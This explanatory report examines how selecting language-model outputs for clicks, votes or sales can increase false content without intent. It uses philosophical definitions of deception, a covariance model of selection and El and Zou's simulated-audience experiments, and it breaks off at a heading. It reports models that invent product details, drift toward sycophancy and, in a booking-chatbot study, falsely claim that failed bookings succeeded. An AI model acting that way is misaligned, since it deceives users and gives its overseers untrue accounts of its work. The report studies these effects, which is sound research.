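# AI-generated personalised deception: how optimising for persuasion and engagement produces falsehoods without intent

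## Persuasion, deception and intent: the terms and the feedback loop

AI-generated personalised deception is false or misleading content that AI systems write for, or direct to, particular people, and that spreads because it scores well on some measure of audience response. Often nobody asks for a falsehood. A company tunes a system to sell more, hold attention or please its users, and the tuning that improves those results also produces false statements.

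In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave a language model the product description of a protective case for the Garmin Fenix 5X, a sports watch, and asked for a one-paragraph sales pitch. Neither the description nor the model's original pitch mentioned the case's material. After El and Zou trained the model on the choices and comments of simulated shoppers, its pitch for the same case advertised a "soft and flexible silicone material", even though the model had been instructed to stay true to the description.

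El and Zou call the detail fabricated because the description didn't include it. The claim is unsupported but not necessarily false, since the case may really be silicone. Several of the definitions below depend on that difference.

### The loop

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, using patterns it learned from other text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples or feedback. In the silicone case, the feedback loop used an audience of simulated shoppers. The model wrote two pitches for each product, and the simulated shoppers read both and picked one. The researchers discarded the pitch that the majority rejected and fine-tuned the model to make text like the winner more probable.

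The shoppers saw the pitches but not the product description, so they could not check whether a detail was true or invented. Their choices therefore did not reward pitches for following the instruction to stay true to the description.

The same feedback loop can be built in other ways. In reinforcement learning, each output earns a numerical reward, and training makes higher-reward outputs more likely. Asking people to judge every output is slow, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would score an output, and use its predictions as the reward. Some loops involve no training, as when an advertiser has a model write twenty headlines, tries them on customers and keeps the one with the most clicks. A social media feed also creates a loop when it gives more space to posts that drew a reaction.

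The loop usually measures an engagement metric (a measure of audience reactions such as clicks, likes, shares or time spent) or a count of sales, votes or approving ratings. These are all proxies, which are measurable quantities that a system optimises in place of what its owner wants. For example, a shop may want customers to be happy with what they bought, but on the day of the sale it can only count the purchase.

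### Words for false and misleading content

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether the content is true or false. A pitch that describes a case as silicone is persuasion whether or not the case is silicone. Manipulation usually means influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for instance through pressure or false urgency, and it can work without any false sentences. Its relation to deception is disputed. According to the preface of the philosophical study *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), its author set out to explain deception as a kind of manipulation but abandoned the idea.

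Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, defines it as content that contradicts the best available evidence, and disinformation as the subset that people spread deliberately. Not all researchers follow this usage. The disinformation test in El and Zou's experiments checks a text only for figures or other quantitative claims that its source lacks, so it would count accidental errors as well as deliberate deception.

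A "hallucination" is a plausible output that contains fabricated or inaccurate information. In Shao's example, from February 2025, the AI-written summary in Google's search results cited an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Google did not want its users to believe the claim and had nothing obvious to gain if they did.

Deception is the hardest of these words to pin down, and three accounts of it give different verdicts on the watch case.

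### Deception as intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Without the requirement of intention, the definition would be too broad, because a white object under coloured light would count as deceiving whoever looked at it.

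In the entry's example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks the talk is about C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers accept that she has deceived him inadvertently. Many others say that she has only misled him, using "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent.

A looser version, which the entry takes from the philosopher Thomas Carson, requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim is true, not that he believes it is false. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous, then on Carson's version he has deceived her. Michael did still intend her to believe him.

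The silicone pitch meets the traditional test only if the model has beliefs and intentions and used them here. Whether it has them is an open question, and there is no evidence that it used them here. Carson's version doesn't require a belief about the material but still requires an intention. If the case is not silicone, then on this account a buyer who trusted the pitch has been misled without anyone deceiving her.

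### Deception as function

Biologists could not use that definition because most of the deceivers they study have no intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) seek one definition that covers both the firefly and the human liar.

They start from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who measures the information that a message m carries about a state of the world q as

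I(m, q) = log₂ ( P(q | m) / P(q) )

where P(q) is the probability of q before the message and P(q | m) the probability after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shopper gives a watch case a 40% chance of being silicone, and an 80% chance once she has read the pitch. The pitch has carried log₂ 2, or one bit, of information. If the case is in fact plastic, that bit raised the probability of a state that does not obtain, and Skyrms counts it as misinformation. Deception, for him, is misinformation that a sender transmits systematically, to its own benefit and at the receiver's cost.

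Artiga and Paternotte object to defining deception by costs and benefits, because white lies that help the listener and spiteful lies that hurt the teller are deceptions too. They define it by function instead, meaning the effect that explains why a thing exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. On their definition, something is deceptive if it has the function of causing a misinformed state (or of keeping a piece of information from its target) and does cause such a state. The function can come from a person's intention, or from a process of selection that kept the thing because it misinformed.

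AI researchers have adopted similar definitions, largely to avoid settling what goes on inside a model. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) says that a system behaves deceptively when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than seeking the truth. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intent out of its definition because the field does not yet know whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. Critics have argued, however, that Skyrms's formula labels some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. A later survey with the same short title, *AI Deception* (2025), also concedes that the basic functional definition suits a single bluff better than a long exchange in which the deceiver adapts to the target's changing beliefs.

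The silicone pitch counts as deception only if the case isn't silicone and the word survived because of the false belief it produces. A single pitch isn't enough to establish the second condition, because shoppers may have liked the winning style for its enthusiasm or its mention of colours, with "silicone" as a side effect. Evidence that invented details function to deceive would be a pattern in which pitches with them win more often than the same pitches without them, because buyers believe the details.

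A further difficulty is that the reward for producing the belief that the case is soft silicone is the same whether that belief is true or false. If an accurate description would have sold the case just as well, the falsity is incidental. The functional account applies most clearly when the product is plain and the truth would have sold it less well than an invented attraction, because only a false description could then have earned the higher reward.

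### Speech indifferent to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the name "bullshit" to speech that aims to influence an audience and is indifferent to whether it is true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned the idea into a measurement. For each of a set of statements they recorded the probability p that a model internally assigns to its being true, which they read off the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, and whether the model asserts it (y = 1) or denies it (y = 0). Their index is

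BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. An honest speaker's assertions follow its beliefs, so r is near +1. A consistent liar's assertions invert them, so r is near −1. Both score close to 0, because the liar, too, has to keep track of the truth. A speaker whose assertions have nothing to do with its beliefs scores close to 1.

This account fits the silicone pitch best, and it applies whatever the case is made of. Even if the case is silicone, the pitch is true only by luck, because neither the description nor the shoppers' votes tied the word "silicone" to the actual material. But Frankfurt's speaker has a purpose, and it is unclear who fills that role here. Liang and colleagues cite a distinction between "hard" bullshit, which hides a motive from the audience, and "soft" bullshit, which is only indifferent to the truth. The pitch is at least soft bullshit. Liang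 and colleagues also credit models with an "effective intent", meaning whatever outcome the system prioritises in practice, whereas an earlier view placed the intent with the designers. On their reading, the effective intent behind the pitch is to sell, so it could count as hard bullshit too.

### Error that follows the reward

Artiga and Paternotte accept that any good definition of deception must distinguish it from error. A defender of the traditional account can object that deception without intent is just error, but Artiga and Paternotte separate the two by function, using tufted capuchin monkeys as an example. Low-ranking capuchins sometimes give a predator alarm when there is no predator, which distracts dominant animals and leaves food unguarded. A capuchin that mistakes a shadow for a predator also gives an alarm and causes the same false belief in its neighbours, but that call does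 not have the function of misinforming them. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) applies the point to people, arguing that if the function of someone's behaviour was to mislead, the victim's false belief was not an accident, even if the person did not intend to deceive.

When a language model lacks a detail about a product, its random errors should fall on both sides, some favouring the product and some not, while errors shaped by a reward should lean towards whatever earns it. Liang and colleagues put a model in a virtual shop, where users asked whether a product had a certain feature, and counted its answers in cases where its information did not specify the feature. Before training, the model said that the feature was present in 20.9% of cases and absent in 16.8%, which is nearly balanced. After training towards immediate user satisfaction, the figures were 84.5% and 5.8%.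 Where the model had explicit information that the product lacked the feature, claims that it was present rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

The model's internal estimates of the facts seem to have degraded less than its reporting of them. The setting was simulated and another language model sorted the answers, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real shop. But ordinary error does not explain a shift of that size in one direction.

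A rewarded falsehood can still begin as an ordinary error. The first "silicone" may have been a chance guess. Artiga and Paternotte consider a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse a signal. They class this as collective error, because the misuse has not yet spread because of its effect. Once selection preserves the misuse because of its effect on receivers, they class it as deception. They allow such selection to be recent and short-lived, which suits software, since one training run in El and Zou's experiment took an hour or two on a single processor. Deception without intent, then, occurs when messages systematically cause false beliefs and persist because they are rewarded, though no person or system set out to mislead.

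### Whose intent is missing

"Without intent" can describe the model, its operator or the platform, and one of these can have intent when the others do not. A fraudster who uses a model to write false advertisements has the intent that the traditional account requires, even if the model and the website that carries the advertisements have none.

The operator is the business, campaign or individual that runs the model. In the silicone case example, this was the research team, which instructed the model to stay faithful to the product description. A shopkeeper using the same system might see sales rise and never check a pitch against the product. That would be careless, but the shopkeeper might have no wish to deceive. The platform, which hosts the messages or decides who sees them, is further removed from the pitch. Its software may record that a pitch sold well without any information about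 what the case is made of.

An operator's position depends on what she knows. Suppose the shopkeeper discovers that the pitches now name materials that no supplier ever listed, and leaves the system running. She has not written or chosen any false sentence, but she is knowingly showing buyers claims she has no reason to believe, which brings her close to the case of Michael and his bridge. If she keeps the system because the invented materials sell, she has adopted the misleading effect as her own purpose, so it now results from her intention as well as from a selection process. If she keeps it because it is cheap and fast, and sees the inventions as a regrettable side effect, she foresees the false beliefs without aiming at them. Philosophers and courts treat foreseeing an effect differently from aiming at it, but in either case she can no longer say that she did not know. The same applies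 to a platform whose own data show that the messages it promotes are false.

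## Why selecting for clicks or sales can select for falsehood

A shopkeeper who never checks her pitches against her products can end up with more false pitches than she started with, even if she would prefer true ones. This can happen whenever a few of the messages are false and a procedure keeps or repeats messages according to a score, such as clicks or sales. Biologists use an equation derived by George Price to describe the same process when organisms with different traits leave different numbers of offspring. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* explains that the equation holds for any mode of transmission, including learning and culture, so it also applies to messages.

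### The covariance formula

Let f be 1 for a false message and 0 for a true one, so that the average of f, written E[f], is the share of false messages. Let w be the weight that selection gives a message, such as the number of clicks it gets. A message that made up a fraction p of the stock makes up p × w / E[w] after one round of selection. (Dividing by the average weight keeps the fractions adding up to 1.) The new share of falsehoods is therefore E[fw] / E[w], and the change in the share is

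E[fw] / E[w] − E[f] = Cov(f, w) / E[w]

where Cov(f, w), the covariance, is E[fw] − E[f]E[w]. Biologists often scale w so that its average is 1, which leaves the shorter form in *The Price Equation Program*, where the change in a trait z is simply Cov(w, z).

Because f takes only two values, the covariance has a simple form. If q is the share of falsehoods, w₁ the average weight of false messages and w₀ the average weight of true ones, then

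Cov(f, w) = q(1 − q)(w₁ − w₀)

The share of falsehoods rises in a round exactly when false messages get more weight on average than true ones. This can happen without anyone measuring f. The factor q(1 − q) is zero when q is zero, so if a model never produced a false pitch, selecting among its pitches could not yield one.

The formula assumes that messages pass from one round to the next unchanged. *Price's equation made clear* separates selection from transmission, which covers every change not caused by selection and has its own term in the full equation. Transmission matters for language models because a fine-tuned model learns from the winning pitches instead of storing and repeating them. It may pick up a habit, such as naming an attractive material, and apply it to products whose pitches were never in the competition.

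### A worked example

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 2% of a large stock of messages are false, and that people click on false messages 6% of the time and true ones 5% of the time. The covariance between falsehood and click rate is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.000196. Dividing this by the average click rate, 0.0502, gives the effect of one round of selection in proportion to clicks: the share of falsehoods rises by about 0.4 percentage points, to 2.4%.

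Each further round multiplies the ratio of false to true messages by 6/5. After ten rounds, the ratio has grown about sixfold and 11% of the messages are false. After twenty rounds, it has grown 38-fold and 44% are false. False messages become the majority in the twenty-second round. Over the first twenty rounds, the average click rate rises only from 5.0% to 5.4%, so an operator who tracked only clicks would see a modest improvement while the share of false messages grew about 22-fold.

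The calculation assumes that every false message keeps its one-point advantage indefinitely, so the audience neither tires of them nor learns to spot them. It also assumes that messages are copied exactly, no new falsehoods enter, nobody removes old ones, the stock is large enough for luck to average out, and only clicks decide which messages survive. Real systems break all of these assumptions to some degree.

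### Three ways of selecting

An A/B test, which shows two versions to randomly chosen users and keeps the better one, weights each message by its chance of winning. With the same click rates as before, and 1,000 people seeing each version, a false message beats a true one about 84% of the time. If an operator draws both versions from the stock and copies the winner, one round raises the share of falsehoods from 2% to 3.3%. With 10,000 people per version, the share rises to almost 4%, because a larger test is less noisy and so more reliably picks the message that draws more clicks.

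The training in El and Zou's experiments is another case of copying the winner, since it kept the pitch that most simulated shoppers preferred. A majority vote also doesn't measure how strongly each shopper feels. If eleven of twenty shoppers mildly like an invented detail, the pitch containing it wins, even if the other nine would never buy from the seller again because of that detail.

A second procedure is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n drafts, a reward model scores them and the operator uses the highest-scoring one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that this selection changes the frequency of any feature by n × Cov(f, Uⁿ⁻¹), where f is 1 if a draft has the feature and 0 otherwise, and U is the probability that another draft from the model scores no higher. The probability of choosing a false draft is at most the probability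 that the n drafts include one. If 2% of the model's drafts are false and n = 20, that limit is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, and selection reaches it if every false draft outscores every true one.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the highest-scoring of n drafts beats a single ordinary draft at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or about 95% for n = 20. If no two drafts tie, the win rate is exactly n/(n + 1), whether the top drafts score well because they are clear or because they are false. An operator therefore can't use a high win rate as evidence of good content.

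Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They maximise the average reward minus β times this divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the solution:

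new probability = original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same reweighting as before with w = exp(reward / β), so the share of falsehoods changes by the same covariance formula.

The size of the change depends on β. If the reward in the example is the click rate itself, β = 0.05 raises the share of falsehoods from 2% to 2.4%, about as much as one round of selection by clicks. With β = 0.01 the share is 5.3%, and with β = 0.002 it is 75%. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the click rate, β = 1/20 gives exactly the same result as twenty rounds of selection. With no penalty, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, so the share of falsehoods is 100% if that text is false and zero otherwise. Actual training only approximates these optima.

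Shapira and colleagues tested whether the effect of selection depends on which kind of reply scores higher on average, those that endorse a user's mistake or those that correct it. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies of each kind for every question. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of n replies (best-of-n selection) produced more agreement with the error as n grew. On the questions where correction scored higher, it produced less. The scores came from reward models rather than clicks or sales, but the experiment supports the claim that selection can favour truth or falsehood depending on what the score rewards.

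### Why false messages can score higher

Whether falsehood covaries positively with clicks and sales is an empirical question. Fabricated claims became more common in most of El and Zou's tests but less common in one model's social media posts. Some studies of social networks have found that false news spreads further than true news. There are also general reasons to expect a positive covariance in many settings.

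A seller can say only a few true things about a plain watch case, but could falsely claim any attraction that any case has ever had. Allowing false claims as well as true ones therefore makes the best available message at least as attractive as the best true one. False messages aren't necessarily more attractive on average, since many are dull or put people off.

This difference can make the early results of selection misleading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine in ten false messages draw clicks 4% of the time and the tenth draws them 12% of the time. False messages then average 4.8%, just below the 5% for true ones, so the first round of selection lowers the share of falsehoods from 2% to 1.9%. In later rounds the falsehoods with the 12% click rate multiply, raising the share to 14% after five rounds and 93% after ten. An operator auditing the system after one round would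 conclude that selecting for clicks was making it more honest. Shapira and colleagues find that the same can happen in reinforcement learning, where a small number of responses with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of change as optimisation becomes stronger.

People often can't check a claim when they respond to it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot trained to help simulated users book things such as flights. The booking tool returned an error that the users could not see, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The false report earned a higher weight in the formula than the true one because the users rating them could not tell which was true.

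The example also depends on the user giving a rating before learning that the booking is missing. A real traveller would find out at the airport, if not earlier, but by then the rating would already be in the training data. Williams and colleagues list this short-sightedness among the reasons to expect flawed feedback from real users. Clicks are an extreme case, since people decide whether to click on a headline before reading anything else.

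### What can cancel or reverse the advantage

If the score includes the losses a falsehood causes, the covariance can fall to zero or below. If the click rates in the example were sales per hundred visitors, a false pitch would sell six cases and a true one five. If a sixth of the deceived buyers then returned their case and the shop counted only the sales that stood, both pitches would earn five and selection would no longer favour either. If instead satisfied buyers bought again and deceived buyers didn't, the true pitch would earn ten sales and the false one six, and selection would work against falsehood.

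Returns and lost repeat purchases can correct for false claims only if the system counts them, and for long enough. A test that ends after a week misses most returns and nearly all second purchases, as does a system that counts clicks while another department handles refunds. Some falsehoods are also never followed by a transaction that could correct them. A tourist may buy from a shop only once, and a voter who discovers that a campaign message was false can't take the vote back.

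Fact-checking works by removing false messages before selection favours them. In the example, catching one false message in six before each round is enough to hold the share of false messages at 2%. A check that always missed the same kinds of falsehood would lose its effect over time, because those falsehoods would survive and multiply.

Unlike refunds, a damaged reputation can make a shop's true messages less persuasive along with its false ones, because a buyer who learns that the shop deceived her may distrust everything it writes. The shop loses money, but this does little to steer its own tuning process towards true messages. Reputation mainly moves customers from one shop to another, and only if they can tell which shops are honest.

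### Goodhart's law and what the proxy leaves out

Clicks and sales are proxies. Goodhart's law, the general warning about proxies, is that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. This is the familiar later form of a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) cites four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, two of which apply directly to selection by clicks. The regressional mechanism arises whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone and gets some tall players who are not very good. The extremal mechanism arises when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the correlation no longer holds. Among ordinary headlines, for example, more clicks may well mean a more useful article, but the most-clicked headlines may attract clicks for some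 other reason.

Goodhart's law does not always hold. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between proxy and goal. For a headline, G might be its worth to the reader and ξ every other source of clicks. If G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ, then selecting messages with ever higher M keeps raising G. They call this case benign, even though the correlation between G and M among the selected messages shrinks towards zero.

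The result is different when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. An extremely high score then almost always comes from an extreme discrepancy. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, large discrepancies also tend to occur where the goal is low, and the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum as selection tightens. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly shows that proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores if the discrepancy has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's. So the harm from selecting on clicks depends on whether a few messages, such as invented scandals, attract a huge number of clicks for reasons unrelated to their worth. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on which real metrics have such tails.

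Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) reaches a stronger conclusion from different assumptions. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but a constraint such as limited time or space prevents them all from increasing forever. A machine optimises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because as long as one is above its minimum, the machine can score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

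Their main theorem gives two conditions under which this eventually lowers the person's utility below any given level. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility must be compact. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Under these conditions, the result holds for every incomplete proxy and every optimisation method.

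Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender that has four valued attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose also, as an addition to their example, that these two start at 1, the other two start at 7, and none can fall below zero. Utility is then 16 at the start. As the recommender shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, utility climbs to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5, and then falls to about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero. It is hard for an operator to know when to stop because the early gains are real.

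Truthfulness is an omitted attribute in any system that counts only clicks. But the theorem applies only where truthfulness competes with clicks for something scarce, such as the space in a headline, and not where an accurate description also sells best. The theorem also describes the limit of endless optimisation and does not give a time by which the losses must appear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can end up better off if the machine holds the omitted attributes constant. They show that the person can also end up better off by revising the proxy as circumstances change, provided the machine does not waste resources or move too fast for the revisions.

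### Competition

A shopkeeper who learns all this could stop selecting pitches by sales, or throw out every pitch she can't verify, but she could then lose sales to a competitor that uses false ones. Suppose two shops share a hundred customers equally, and one starts using false pitches that sell six cases for every five that true pitches sell. That shop now gets about 55 of the customers. If the other shop does the same, they are back to 50 each, but all the customers are now reading false pitches. Each shop still sells more by using false pitches, whatever the other does.

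The covariance formula also applies to the shops, where f indicates whether a shop uses false pitches and w is its growth. If each shop's market share grows in proportion to its sales, the honest shop's share falls from 50% to about 14% after ten rounds. None of the owners needs to choose deception for this to happen. An owner who avoids false pitches keeps her own out of the market, but as her shop shrinks, her customers move to shops that still use them.

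El and Zou call this a race to the bottom. They argue that the public usually bears the costs of deceptive marketing, while the organisations that deploy the models pay only if a court holds them liable. Economists call this a market failure. El and Zou's experiments do not test the race, because no firm in them grew, shrank or left the market.

The argument also depends on the advantage of lying lasting. As false pitches become common, buyers may start to discount all pitches, which would shrink the gain from lying but also hurt honest sellers whose claims nobody can verify. If buyers can easily check claims, a shop can win customers by being honest. A firm with large profits or loyal customers can afford to lose some sales. If a rule against false claims binds every seller and someone enforces it, honest sellers no longer lose sales to dishonest ones. A small shop with thin margins, selling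 to strangers who can't check its claims, has none of these protections.

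## Language models trained to win clicks, votes and sales

The watch-case pitch with the invented silicone came from one of three simulated contests in which El and Zou trained models to win sales, votes and likes. They then counted false and harmful statements in the models' writing. In early 2024, Meta had already tested a model trained on real Facebook users' clicks, but its researchers published no count of false claims. The evidence about falsehood therefore comes mainly from the simulations, while Meta's test is the main evidence that this kind of training works on real audiences.

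### Three contests before a simulated audience

In each contest, a model turned a source text into a short piece of persuasion. It wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each contest had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts required accuracy as well as success, so a post, for example, had to aim for "the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

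GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the audience by role-playing 20 characters from a dataset of film roles, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two texts, commented on them and chose one. The prompts presented the texts as two products or two rival candidates, although both came from the same source. The characters had no option to decline to buy or vote.

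The models that did the writing were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. El and Zou trained each of them in two ways. The simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, makes the texts that most characters chose more probable by minimising the loss

L_RFT = −E[log π(m* | a)]

where a is the source, m* is the winning text together with the reasoning that the model wrote before it, and π(m* | a) is the probability that the model gives to m*.

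The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the characters wrote about the two texts, m₁ and m₂:

L_TFB = L_RFT − λ E[Σᵢ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)]

Here tᵢ is the comment of character i, the sum runs over all 20 characters, and λ, the weight on the comments, was 1. Unlike a vote, which shows only which pitch won, a comment can show which part of it appealed. A model trained with text feedback wrote the silicone pitch. For the same case, a model trained with rejection fine-tuning mentioned "high-quality materials", which is vague but hard to call false.

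Neither loss has a term for accuracy, so the instruction to stay faithful mattered in training only if ignoring it cost votes.

### What the models gained and what else changed

The characters compared each trained model's texts with its untrained version's. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, checked the sales pitches for misrepresentation, the speeches for populist language and the posts for encouragement of unsafe acts. It also checked the speeches and posts for figures that were not in the source, which El and Zou call disinformation. All the results below are percentages.

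| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** win rate | – | 50.1 | 50.5 | – | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| **Elections:** win rate | – | 52.4 | 53.0 | – | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| "Disinformation" | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
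| Populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| **Social media:** win rate | – | 55.4 | 57.5 | – | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| "Disinformation" | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

A win rate of 50% means the audience had no preference between the trained and untrained versions. El and Zou report gains as the "excess win rate", which is the win rate minus 50%. Their "6.3% increase in sales" therefore means a trained Llama's pitches won 56.3% of paired comparisons. The total number of purchases could not rise, because every character had to buy one of the two products.

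The largest relative change was in Qwen's social media posts. With text feedback, the share containing invented figures rose 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, although its posts also won more likes than before. According to the covariance formula, selection would produce such a fall if posts with invented figures lost more often than other posts, but El and Zou did not test that explanation.

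Of the election measures, populist language changed most in percentage points. One untrained model's speech called the candidate a "defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Such language need not contain a false statement, but El and Zou count it as a harm because it oversimplifies issues and divides people.

El and Zou's abstract pairs a gain with a harm for each of the three contests, but only the social media figures all come from one training run. The 6.3-point gain in sales came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7% in relative terms. The abstract pairs that gain with a 14.0% rise, which came from Llama with text feedback. The 4.9-point gain in votes also came from Llama with text feedback, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism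 came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points.

At least one mismatch understates the harm. Llama's 4.9-point election gain came with a 26.2% rise in disinformation, which is more than the abstract gives. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a commentary in the newsletter *The Batch*, takes its gains and harms from the same Qwen runs throughout. Based on those figures, the sales contest looks like odd evidence of a trade-off, because Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won only 50.5% of comparisons.

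### How firm the increases are

The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is a relative increase, from about 23 pitches in 1,024 before training to about 27 after it. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and the whole difference comes from the first round, when it flagged 1.76% of the untrained model's pitches and 2.73% of the trained model's. In the second and third rounds, it flagged 2.54% for both models.

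El and Zou repeated the contests with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won again, with win rates of up to 58.8%. On average across both models and both methods, misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. Invented figures in social media posts became more common in only one of the four runs, again the run that trained Qwen with text feedback.

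This repeat also gives a rough idea of the noise. The writing prompts contain nothing about the audience, so an untrained model should score about the same in both experiments. Yet untrained Qwen put invented figures in 1.66% of its posts in the first experiment and 2.70% in the second, while untrained Llama did so in 7.78% and 5.86%. The fall in Llama's rate after training is not much larger than the gap between its two untrained rates.

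If false statements in the first experiment are treated as counts out of 1,024, only the increase in Qwen's posts clearly exceeds chance. The direction of the other results is still some evidence that training increases harm. With the film characters, 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained and an untrained model showed more harm after training, as did 13 of 20 with the second audience. These comparisons overlap because each untrained model is the baseline for two trained ones.

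The automatic judge is another source of uncertainty. El and Zou checked 20 texts by hand for each kind of harm, half of them positive cases and half negative. GPT-4o's verdict matched theirs on 18 of the 20 for four of the five harms, and on 16 for unsafe encouragement. But ten negative cases are too few to reveal a small rate of false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one clean pitch in a hundred, a model that never misrepresented anything would appear to do so about 1% of the time. Such false alarms would affect trained and untrained models alike, so they could produce a rise by themselves only if the trained models' style triggered them more often.

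The disinformation test that GPT-4o applied misses every false claim that contains no number. It also gives a small numerical error the same weight as a wholly invented statistic. A post about a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta counts as disinformation because it gave 80 dead where the article said at least 78. For the misrepresentation test, which follows the wording of US consumer law, GPT-4o judged whether a pitch recommends, justifies or minimises unfair or deceptive conduct, rather than whether each claim matches the product description.

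### The test with human shoppers

El and Zou tested whether the gains carried over to people by showing 49 pairs of product descriptions to 40 paid volunteers. In each pair, one description came from Llama before training and the other from a trained version that had won about 56% of its simulated comparisons. Two groups of 20 volunteers each judged about half of the pairs, and 38 of the 40 passed the attention checks. Of 925 choices, 520 (56.2%) favoured the trained model's text.

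El and Zou report a two-sided p-value of about 0.00016, meaning that a split at least this uneven would be very rare if people had no preference. Their calculation treats the 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them and 19 people saw each pair, so the real uncertainty is larger. No one spent money or received a product.

The result is good evidence that training on simulated shoppers can produce pitches that people like, but it doesn't show that people prefer false pitches. If 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresent the product, a set of 49 would contain about one, which is far too few to account for the preference.

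The same arithmetic applies to the simulated audiences. If every additional flagged text had an even chance of winning without its false claim and was certain to win with it, the additional misrepresentations would explain 0.16 points of the 5.9-point gain in Llama's sales run with text feedback. The additional invented figures would explain about 1.6 points of the 7.5-point gain in Qwen's social media run. Most of the gain in both runs must have come from something else, such as a livelier style or false claims that the tests did not detect. A shop or campaign could perhaps have kept most of the benefit without the measured falsehoods.

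El and Zou acknowledge that the simulated audience may also have rewarded stylistic habits it shared with the model that wrote the text. They add that real users know about the world and can penalise invented claims, which film characters played by GPT-4o mini had little chance to do. *The Batch*'s commentary calls the small number of personas a significant limitation.

### A courtroom test with stronger training

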